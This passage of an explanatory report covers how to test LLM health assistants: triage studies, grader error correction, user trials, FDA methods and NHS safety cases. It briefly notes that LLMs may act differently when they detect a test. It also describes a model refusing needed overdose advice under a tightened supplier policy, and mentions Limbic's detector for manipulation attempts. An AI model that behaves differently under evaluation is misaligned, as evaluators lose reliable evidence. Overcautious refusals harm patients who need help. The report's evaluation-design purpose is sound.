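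OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions. The test had told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask a follow-up question. The researchers argued that the chatbot was unlikely to perform better in real use, because real patients give less complete information than the test cases did.

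In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of format by giving the same 60 cases to six general models. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases 17% of the time. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter answer.

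In every free-text miss, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders had to score as "within 24–48 hours". Many of the replies also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. OpenAI was therefore right that the format matters, although the models' results were no better with free text. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they could not show how it would have done in a real conversation.

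The January results are probably out of date for the current product. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in replies from a newer model than in replies written by other physicians. OpenAI began opening the health product to all American adults on 23 July, according to an update to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026).

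The hospital group can avoid much of this argument by scoring what the assistant does. It should run each case through the screen that patients will use and record whether a nurse receives an alert. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting answers to the model's likely questions, so that the test allows for questions before a decision. They also note that LLMs may behave differently when they detect a test, which is another reason to make the cases look like ordinary conversations.

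The group must also decide beforehand whether the answer "go to hospital if it gets worse" counts as a miss. It should count as one for a patient with a swollen calf after a hip replacement, because no nurse would know about her.

### LLM graders and how to correct them

Conventional software can record whether a nurse received an alert, but it can't easily judge whether 5,000 replies about wound care were sound. An LLM grader is a second LLM that scores the replies, usually against written criteria. It is fast and cheap, but it misses some errors and marks some sound answers as wrong.

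When errors are rare, false alarms can easily make up most of the flags. Suppose a grader flags 4% of the assistant's answers. Clinicians have found that it catches 90% of true errors and clears 97% of sound answers, so it wrongly flags the other 3%. If e is the true error rate, then:

0.04 = 0.90 × e + 0.03 × (1 − e)

e = (0.04 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = about 1.1%

The true rate is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for imperfect screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM graders.

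If the grader clears 98% of sound answers instead of 97%, the same 4% flag rate implies a true error rate of about 2.3%. At 20,000 conversations a month with one answer each, the assistant would then give about 455 faulty answers a month instead of 230. If the grader cleared only 96%, the formula would give an error rate of zero, because false alarms alone could account for every flag.

Someone has to measure the grader's accuracy against human judgement. Clinicians would need to check about 1,100 sound answers to measure its 97% accuracy on sound answers to within one percentage point either way. They would also need true errors to measure its 90% accuracy on those, and a random sample of 1,000 answers might contain only about ten. The group could collect errors from earlier versions or plant some, though planted errors may be easier to catch.

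Lee and colleagues show how to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test and the human-checked sample. Once the test is very large, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-checked sample, so automatically grading another 100,000 answers would barely narrow the interval. A human-checked sample is therefore necessary, however good the grader seems.

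The group may need a new sample after a big change to the assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against assuming that a grader has the same error rate on two different models. It also warns that when two models score almost the same, a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

A well-built grader can agree with human reviewers as closely as they agree with one another. Wu and colleagues compared their grader with 1,410 judgements by three physicians. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader agreed with the physicians at 0.80, and the physicians agreed with one another at 0.78.

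Disagreement about the right answer is harder to fix. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a doctor review 15 disputed replies. In all 15 cases, the doctor agreed with at least one of the two LLM graders about what the reply recommended, but accepted the test's range of correct answers in only six.

### Mistakes in the test itself

Financial questions often have one correct figure, which should make them easier to score. *Show Your Work* (2026), a test of small open models published in November, has 1,000 questions about 90 financial reports from 45 large US companies. All but one of the reports date from 2026, which reduces the risk that the models saw them in training. Each question comes with three pages, only one of which is the answer page. The model must give the figure, the page and the exact line, or reply that it can't find the answer, which is the right response to 125 of the questions.

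A program can check these replies without an LLM grader, but an answer with a wrong figure can still pass every check on the evidence. The test reports the share of all answers that do so as the "confident-wrong" rate. For example, a model might quote the right line but take last year's figure from it. A bank's assistant could make the same mistake with a table of charges, and the customer would see a convincing source beside the wrong fee.

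The builders of the test also checked samples of 100 of their own questions by hand before the main runs, and only 87, 76 and 96 passed in the first three rounds. The faults were in the wording, and the builders revised their method each time. Even if only 4% of a bank's test questions are faulty, the bank can't enforce a 1% error limit until someone has reviewed each failure.

Questions that need more interpretation are harder for people as well. *Fin-RATE* (2026), another test based on US company filings, has three sets of 2,500 questions, on which human experts scored 92%, 83% and 86%. At those scores, "as good as an expert" would be a low standard for an assistant that explains bank charges. On questions about changes over several years, misunderstanding the question caused about 35% of the models' errors. Models often summarised each year when they were asked for the trend.

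### Averages that hide severe errors

An error rate can look small because of what evaluators count. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments in which an LLM wrote clinical notes from 25 consultation transcripts. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

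The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). They classed 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), including 286 major omissions. Doctors use whole notes, however, and per 100 notes these counts come to about 19 major hallucinations and 64 major omissions.

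The overall rates also combine good and bad versions of the system. Rewriting the instructions cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10, across 25 notes. In another experiment, the LLM extracted the facts from the transcript before writing the note. This produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, even though the method sounds safer. The result is relevant to the hospital group if it copies UpDoc's design, which has a similar extraction step. These models are old now, but a newer one could still do worse after a change that looks like an improvement.

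Omissions were also the main problem in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They tested 20 LLMs and four medical tools that search reference sources, using 100 cases with ten variants of each. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested.

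The benchmark's grader probably overstates the omissions somewhat, because it often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The cases were also mostly outpatient problems, not emergencies, so the hospital group can't use the benchmark's miss rate as an estimate of its own. But all the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice, and that finding applies directly to the group's test set.

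The ChatGPT Health test contains a more extreme example of a misleading average. The chatbot under-triaged in 9% of the 480 replies with a single right answer, including 28 of the 32 replies about asthma. In another scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The chatbot displayed its crisis helpline banner in all 16 runs of this scenario, but in none of another 16 that added laboratory results and vital signs. The hospital group should therefore report the worst result for any kind of emergency next to the average.

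### Languages and groups nobody tested

Most published tests don't cover the full range of patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies. Of these, 87% used only English text, and only two tested the LLM on data from institutions or populations not involved in its development.

Suppose 40 of the 400 patients who need urgent care each month write in a second language, and the assistant misses 6% of them but only 0.4% of the others. Its overall miss rate would be 0.96%, just within the limit, but over 60% of the missed patients would be second-language patients. In a test of 628 urgent cases with the same mix, about 63 would come from these patients. A perfect score on those 63 would show only that their miss rate was below about 4.6%. Showing that it was below 1% would require a perfect score on 299 cases from these patients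 alone.

For the same reason, a test that finds no significant difference between groups may be too small to detect one. In clear-cut cases that needed prompt care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 19 of 112 replies about Black patients and 16 of 112 about white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from about 0.5 to 7.5, so the test could not rule out a large disparity.

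Few hospitals could collect 299 urgent cases for every language their patients speak. Translating the English cases is a cheap way to start, but a translator's tidy sentences may not resemble what a frightened patient types. Until the group has enough real cases in a language, it can send patients who use that language straight to the nurses' telephone line.

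## Testing with real users before release

A product can pass every prepared test case and still work badly for real users. People who write test cases know which facts matter and include them. A real patient with a blood clot may mention her sore calf but not the swelling. She may read "this could be serious" and decide to wait until morning, or trust a wrong answer because it sounds confident. A hospital group testing a discharge assistant can only measure these failures by watching people use it.

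### A capable model with ordinary users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose the care they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

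LLMs given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using LLMs, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher than theirs.

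Information went missing at two points. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, probably because users had not told them enough. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The LLMs typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, but only a third of all their suggestions were correct, and users were hardly better than the LLMs at picking out the right ones.

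The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. In two other conversations, users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words. It correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Trust was also a problem, and one participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

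Tests without real users did not predict these results. On exam questions about the same illnesses, the models sometimes scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. When the researchers had an LLM play the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores on the same scenarios. Simulated patients may still help developers find faults quickly, but the hospital group should not treat their results as evidence about its real patients.

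The study used models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Its participants were also acting, with no pain or fear to distract them. A better model will ask better questions, which should recover some of the missing facts, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear how far gains on medical tests will carry over to real users. The discharge assistant still depends on the patient for the facts, but unlike the chatbots in the study, it alerts a nurse itself, so an urgent patient does not have to interpret its answer.

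### The FDA's five methods

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper calls this stage "clinical confirmation" and lists five methods. Innolitics describes them as increasing in rigour and in how much they expose patients to the product.

| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product processes past patients' messages or records, and experts judge the results | Whether it copes with real cases and real wording | How those patients would have answered its questions |
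| Shadow mode | The product runs on live cases, but nobody who acts on them sees its output | How it copes with the current mix of cases, and how many alerts it would send | How patients or staff would react to it |
| Standardised patients | Actors or members of the public play set cases | Whether it draws out the facts and people understand its replies, even in rare emergencies | How people behave when they are ill or frightened |
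| Clinician adjudication | Independent clinicians judge real cases and outputs against criteria fixed in advance | The quality of answers that have no single correct version | Whether patients got better |
| Prospective study | Patients use the product under a plan fixed in advance, sometimes with a randomised comparison group | What happens in real care | Rare harms, unless the study is enormous |

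A maker can combine these methods, for example by having clinicians judge the conversations from a test with actors, ideally without knowing which replies came from the product. The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study. It concedes that these studies may be too small for the usual measures of effectiveness, and it has asked the industry how to set their size. The FDA has not matched the methods to positions on its risk grid, so for now the maker has to choose which to use.

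### Why replay and shadow mode work poorly for conversation

Suppose the hospital group has recorded a call to its telephone line. The nurse asks whether the patient's calf is swollen, and the patient says "yes, since yesterday". When the group replays the call through the assistant, the assistant responds to that answer by asking whether she has a temperature. The recording contains no answer to that question, and her next recorded line would make no sense as a reply.

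The group could avoid the problem by giving the assistant the whole transcript at once. But the assistant would then have the facts that the nurse's questions drew out, so it would look better than it is. Shadow mode has the same weakness, because the patient answers the nurse's questions and never sees the ones the hidden assistant drafts.

Giese (2026), a partner at Innolitics, concludes in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* that neither method will work for interactive devices, and expects that prospective studies with hundreds of people will often be necessary. The conclusion about the two methods is right for whole conversations but a little too broad. The group can use either method to check whether the filter reacts to a patient's opening message, and can use shadow mode to help estimate how many alerts the nurses would get on a Saturday night.

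Both methods suit products whose input does not depend on their output. For example, a bank could run its LLM credit assessor on every mortgage application for a month while staff decided as usual, because the LLM's assessment would not change an applicant's payslips. But the bank would learn only whether accepted applicants repaid, so it could not tell whether the LLM was right to favour people the staff had refused.

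### Limbic's comparison with human therapists

Limbic, whose voice therapy agent is in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, tested its technology in live conversations. Rollwage and colleagues published the trial in Nature Medicine in March 2026, and Giese describes it in detail. The 227 participants reported problems such as low mood or worry, but no risk of harming themselves. Each had one unscripted session with a licensed human therapist, a general LLM, or the same LLM inside Limbic's "cognitive layer". That layer screens each message, writes tightly constrained instructions for the LLM and checks its draft reply.

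A panel of 22 clinicians trained in cognitive behavioural therapy then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. They used an established scale for judging human therapists, with each item normally scored from 0 to 6. The constrained LLMs averaged 4.5, higher than both the bare LLMs (3.2) and the human therapists. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions passed a mark that only the top tenth of human-led sessions reached.

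The researchers used four foundation models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. The models varied in quality on their own, but their scores converged when they were used with Limbic's layer. This suggests that much of the performance came from the layer and supports testing the whole configuration.

Some of the layer's components were much less impressive when Limbic tested them separately. It reported most results as F1 scores, which combine two measures. Recall is the share of true cases that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct:

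F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The component that looks for suicidal thoughts or a risk of abuse to others scored 0.69. The one that checks replies for harm or breaches of device rules scored 0.73, and the one that spots sensitive topics scored 0.63. The system was better at detecting attempts to manipulate it or take it off topic (0.84), and worst at judging whether a reply keeps the patient in treatment (0.59). The datasets ranged from 284 to 26,000 examples, but they appear to include examples that Limbic used for tuning, so the tests may have been smaller.

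An F1 score hides the share of dangerous messages a risk detector misses, which is the number that matters most for safety. A detector that catches 95% of dangerous messages, with 54% of its alarms correct, scores 0.69. A detector that catches only 54%, with 95% of its alarms correct, gets the same score. The first would annoy the supervising clinicians with false alarms, while the second would miss nearly half of the patients in danger. The hospital group avoids this problem by setting separate pass marks for missed cases and false alarms.

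The trial was not conclusive, because it left out people at risk of harming themselves. It also covered only single sessions with volunteers, and the rating scale measures how well a therapist conducts a session, not whether the patient recovers. Limbic later used an LLM grader to apply the same scale to 19,674 real conversations, which provided far more data but still none on recovery. Limbic designed the trial of its own technology, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

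### Real patients with a doctor watching

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google and a Boston hospital had 100 patients chat with AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received a transcript of the chat.

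A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The doctor had to stop the chat if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused serious distress, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No conversation met these criteria. After each conversation, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. This suggests that a system designed to interview patients can get far more information from them than the older chatbots did, although the figure is not directly comparable with the Oxford results. Before giving its assessment, AMIE also summarised what it had understood and invited corrections. The hospital group could easily do the same, so that a patient who reads "your calf is sore but not swollen" can correct the summary if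 the calf is swollen.

Having no stops in 100 conversations is limited evidence of safety, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be almost 3%. Clinic staff had also already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE recognises emergencies. Patients had to speak English as their main language and have a computer or similar device other than a phone, which would have excluded many of the people who most need help after an operation.

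### A randomised trial in live care

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses an LLM tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work during visits. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must read a red alert before continuing. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold three-year diplomas in medicine, to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

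The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

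An earlier study of nearly the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had looked much more positive. It covered 39,849 visits but did not randomise individual clinicians. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, but patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. Part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes, because the tool prompts clinicians to write more and the reviewers judged care from the records. The randomised trial also found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the records.

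The trial also examined how clinicians respond to good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and about 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases, a problem that testing the alerts alone would not have shown.

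Some of the tool's faults also appeared only in use. Penda had considered checking each plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In tests, clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient by then and felt awkward about reversing it, so even a correct alert could come too late to help.

The Gates Foundation funded the randomised trial. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. Penda and OpenAI produced the earlier study themselves, with one contributor from the county government, which is another reason to give the randomised trial more weight.

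The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but not a small effect or a rare harm. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A hospital group cannot run a trial that large before every launch.

### Testing legal and financial products with people

These trials all tested health products. For law, *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) offers weaker evidence from Reddit users' accounts of using LLMs in their own disputes. Users described a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 26% where the opponent had one. Posts about invented or incorrect legal information had the lowest share of favourable outcomes, at 15%. Nobody checked these outcomes, and a user who never learned of a missed deadline would not have posted about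 it. The lower share of favourable outcomes against opponents with lawyers could also be due to the lawyers rather than the LLM.

Makers of legal and financial products could adapt the Oxford design. To test the claims tool, its maker could recruit small traders, give each a folder of invoices and messages from an invented dispute, and randomly assign half of them to use the tool. Lawyers would then check every claim form without knowing which traders had used the tool. Some folders should contain two conflicting dates, to test whether traders notice when the tool picks the wrong one.

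A bank could ask customers to use the assistant to find out the fee for repaying a loan early, then write down the amount. If the assistant gives the correct fee in 98% of chats but only 80% of customers write it down correctly, the replies need rewriting even though the assistant passed its accuracy test. This kind of test would also give a British bank useful evidence for the Consumer Duty.

### A method for the discharge assistant

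The hospital group should rely mainly on standardised patients, followed by a small prospective study in which nurses watch every conversation. Using standardised patients is the only one of the five methods that can test the assistant on hundreds of emergencies in real conversation without endangering anyone.

Participants should have been in hospital recently, and should include older people and some who write in a second language. Each would act out one urgent case and two harmless ones, in random order and without knowing which was which. The group running the test should convey the symptoms without giving participants the words for them. A photograph of a swollen leg is better than the phrase "swollen calf", because the participant then has to decide whether and how to mention the swelling.

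The pass mark and sample sizes are the same as for prepared cases: 299 urgent conversations with no misses, or 473 with at most one. At $50 per participant, the amount the AMIE study eventually paid, payments for the larger test would total about $24,000. Nearly every participant needs a different urgent case. If 473 people shared only 20 cases, and the correlation between conversations about the same case were 0.6, the test would provide only as much information as about 32 independent cases.

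The team running the test should record whether a nurse received an alert, then ask each participant what they would do next. If the assistant replies that a nurse will phone and the participant plans to go to bed with the phone off, the alert worked but the patient is still in danger. Clinicians should also read a sample of the harmless conversations to check for bad advice.

The prospective study should follow the testing with actors, because acting cannot reproduce fear or pain. About 200 patients would use the assistant, with their consent and any required ethics approval. A nurse would watch each conversation and could take over under written rules like those in the AMIE study. At ten minutes a conversation, this would take about 33 hours of nursing time. Only about four of the 200 patients would need urgent care, which is too few to confirm the miss rate.

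A randomised trial comparing the assistant with the nurses' telephone line would in principle give stronger evidence. But if the nurses miss 3% of urgent cases and the assistant misses 1%, the trial would need more than 750 urgent cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 400 urgent cases a month, that would take almost four months even if every patient took part, and half of the patients would be relying on an assistant that had not yet met the requirements for release.

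The supervised study is only meant to check whether the acted test was realistic. The group should compare the real patients' opening messages with those the participants wrote. If the patients' messages are shorter or vaguer, the acted test was too easy, and the group should rewrite the cases and repeat the test before anyone uses the assistant without a nurse watching.

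## Writing down the safety evidence

By the end of testing, the hospital group has thousands of scored conversations, a long list of hazards and strong opinions from a few nurses. The people who must decide on the launch saw almost none of the testing, so they need a document that explains, in steps they can check, why the group thinks the discharge assistant is safe enough. Engineers call this a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England expects them for health software.

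### From evidence to a claim

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "the assistant is acceptably safe for adults going home after surgery at our four hospitals". The argument breaks this into smaller, testable claims, for example that the assistant recognises urgent cases and that its alerts reach a nurse in time. The evidence for each might be a test result, an inspection of the code or the nurses' rota. The safety case also lists the conditions under which the main claim holds, such as a nurse being on duty all night.

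Writers are most likely to neglect the argument, because good evidence can look convincing without one. One miss in 473 urgent test cases is a good result, but it supports a claim about real patients only if the cases resemble what patients type, the clinicians labelled them correctly and the group launches the version it tested. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

The conditions help a hospital notice when it is using the assistant in a way the safety case doesn't cover. For example, a ward might start offering it to parents of children who have had their tonsils out. The assistant may answer these parents well, but nobody has argued that it is safe for them to use.

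### The two NHS standards

The NHS has one standard for makers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use it, DCB0160. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that DCB0129 requires a maker to manage clinical risks in proportion to their size, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 asks a hospital to assess the risks again in its own setting, where there may be risks that the maker cannot know about. For example, the maker may have shown that its software sends an alert within two seconds, but nurses will not receive it in the basement if their phones have no signal there.

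The hazard log lists each hazard with its causes, its safeguards and the risk that remains. The safety case report presents the safety argument and summarises the evidence at a particular point, such as before launch. In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks suppliers for both documents and a risk management plan, in a form that lets the user organisation make its own informed assessment. The log must track each hazard from discovery to monitoring, with dates or version numbers so readers can see what changed.

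The clinical safety officer is a named, registered clinician with training in risk management, who approves the main safety documents. The officer understands what a missed infection does to a patient and has a professional registration to protect. However, the maker usually pays the officer's salary. The hospital group both makes and uses its assistant, so in England it would have to meet both standards, and it would do well to appoint a different officer for each.

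NHS England's review explains that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current clinical risk management standards, which generally means taking them seriously but leaves some room to depart from them for good reason. This is a weaker duty than its guide for developers suggests, since *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as "legally required". Parliament has since changed the law so that standards can be made binding on care organisations from July 2025 and on IT suppliers from February 2026. NHS England will probably use these powers in future versions.

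Those versions do not exist yet, and the current texts date from 2018. NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025. Every group wanted clinical risk management to remain compulsory, but every group also found gaps, including AI governance. Participants wanted stricter requirements for high-risk products and more flexibility elsewhere, and they thought the NHS did too little to check compliance. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* announced a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The next step is a report on the responses.

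### AI note-takers

NHS England applies both standards to LLM tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In its April 2025 guidance, NHS England expects the supplier to comply with DCB0129, and the hospital or GP practice to comply with DCB0160 before anyone uses the tool. Two months later, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned that non-compliant tools were widely used.

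The supplier's log for such a tool might include the hazard that the tool records "no allergies" when the patient has mentioned a penicillin allergy. The supplier can measure how often this happens. The hospital has to add the hazards of its own clinics, such as a doctor who sees 30 patients in a morning and signs the notes unread. If the supplier relies on the doctor to catch the penicillin mistake, and the hospital relies on the supplier's error rate, both files can look complete even though nobody controls the hazard.

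NHS England acknowledges that the current standards don't adequately address AI, including ambient voice tools like these. The standards were written for software built and delivered in one long project, not for products that change every few weeks. The consultancy 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160?* describes the hospital's documents as a set to be kept up to date until the hospital retires the system. That is right in principle, but a GP practice with no safety specialist will struggle to reassess a note-taker after every update.

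### One hazard from start to finish

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and it can kill within hours. Suppose a woman writes to the discharge assistant six days after a bowel operation. She feels shivery and "not quite with it", and asks if the antibiotics are to blame. If the reply only lists the side effects of antibiotics, she could die of sepsis even though every sentence in the reply is accurate.

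The group's entry for this hazard might look like this:

| Part of the entry | What the group writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant reassures a patient who has signs of sepsis |
| Causes | The patient uses vague words, the model blames a drug, and the filter misses the phrase |
| Possible harm | Late treatment, organ damage or death |
| Risk before safeguards | Major harm, high likelihood: 4 out of 5 |
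| Safeguards | Follow-up questions about fever and confusion; a fixed rule that alerts a nurse; a call back within 15 minutes; a list of warning signs in the discharge letter |
| Evidence | One miss in 473 urgent test cases; a test of alert delivery; the nurses' rota |
| Residual risk | Major harm, low likelihood: 3 out of 5. Up to four missed urgent cases a month, of all kinds |
| Accepted by | The medical director, with the date and the version of the assistant |

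The scores combine the severity of harm with its likelihood, following an example grid that the NHS supplies with the standards. A score of 3 is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical, so the group has to explain why it can't do more.

*Review of the DCB 0129/0160 Standards Part 6* (2026), by Safehand, a consultancy that runs more than 25 courses a year on the standards, reports much confusion over the headings "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in the NHS template. One hospital might score the initial risk as if the assistant had no filter, while another might treat the filter as an existing control and start from a lower score. The same assistant would then look safer at the outset in the second hospital's assessment.

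Likelihood is also ambiguous. The test result supports a miss rate below 1%, or at most four of the 400 urgent cases a month. A miss seems unlikely for any one patient but almost certain for the hospital, where it could happen four times a month. Using the hospital's likelihood on the same grid would raise the score from 3 to 5, which is unacceptable. The group should therefore write the number of patients next to the score and state whether the likelihood is for one patient or for the whole hospital.

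The 473 cases also cover every kind of emergency. Suppose 60 of them described sepsis and the assistant escalated all 60, while the single miss was a blood clot. The miss rate for sepsis could still be nearly 5%. Until the group has tested 299 sepsis cases without a miss, the log should record this gap. Meanwhile, a nurse could phone the patients at the highest risk of sepsis a few days after they go home, whatever they have told the assistant.

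If the developers fix the missed clot, perhaps by adding a phrase to the filter, the 473 results will describe an older version. The group has to either launch the version it tested or test the new one on fresh cases.

Someone then has to accept the remaining risk. The safety officer is a poor choice because she would be judging her own analysis. The group chooses its medical director, who can pay for more nurses or refuse the launch. The director should see the estimate of about ten seriously harmed patients a year as well as the score. If she accepts the risk because the telephone line misses more cases, the file should also include that comparison.

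### Who may read the evidence

Most safety documents are confidential. The table compares four of them, including the technical file that EU law requires for high-risk AI. A model card is a developer's short description of its model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed the format in 2019, partly to encourage developers to report results for different groups of people.

| Document | Usual contents | Who may read it |
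|---|---|---|
| US device submission | Intended use, description of the device, risk analysis, test results and labelling; for a 510(k), a comparison with an older device | The FDA. The public normally gets a short summary |
| EU technical file | Design, data, risk management, test results, human oversight and a monitoring plan | The notified body, if the product needs one, and national authorities |
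| Bank validation report | The model's purpose, data and assumptions, test results, known limits and the validator's objections | The bank's managers and auditors, and its supervisors |
| Public model card | Intended uses, general test results and known limits, usually with little detail about the training data | Anyone |

Patients and customers can generally read only the least detailed of these documents, which usually describes the foundation model, not the product they are using. The public summary for UpDoc, for example, does not identify an LLM. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a full description of a bank's fraud checks would help fraudsters. The hospital group has fewer such reasons, and could publish a two-page summary of its safety case with the miss rate, the size of the test and the patients the test left out.

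American hospitals are about to lose a legal right to some of this information. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health record software have had to disclose to its users, though not to patients, 31 facts about any predictive tool in it, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of these facts, including who funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it works and who it is for. The software makers must also apply risk management to these tools.

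On 26 October 2026, the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, completed a rule called HTI-5 that removes both duties. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, with some parts starting on 1 January 2027. Publication was due on 28 October, so most of the rule will apply from late December.

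ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final version as significantly scaled back. The final rule kept the cut to AI disclosure. The expected saving of $1.55 billion reported by Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the disclosures cost.

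ONC justified the proposed cut by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A doctor treating a patient probably won't read 31 entries about an alert, but the hospital staff who choose the alert might read them months earlier. Counting how often doctors open the list would miss that use. Under HTI-5, a hospital could still demand the same facts in a contract. Large hospitals will probably get them, while small ones may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

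### What model suppliers leave out

The hospital group can't write its whole safety case alone, because another company built the foundation model. Large suppliers publish model cards or system cards, some over 100 pages long, that report general test results, known weaknesses and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. These are useful for choosing a model, but they seldom show how it handles a worried patient with a wound infection, and a supplier can't know what instructions the group will add.

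In its August 2026 discussion paper, as summarised by Hall Render, the FDA recognises that device makers may know little about how a supplier trained and evaluated the model, what its limits are or when it will change. The supplier's choices can also affect when the model refuses to answer. If the supplier tightens its policy on self-harm, a patient who asks whether she has taken too many painkillers by mistake might get a crisis helpline number instead of the overdose advice she needs, even though the group hasn't changed its own instructions.

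Some of the gaps would remain even if suppliers were completely open. FDA staff observed in 2024 that developers typically cannot know everything in the data used to train generative AI. For example, no supplier could confirm that its model's training data contained no outdated guideline on sepsis.

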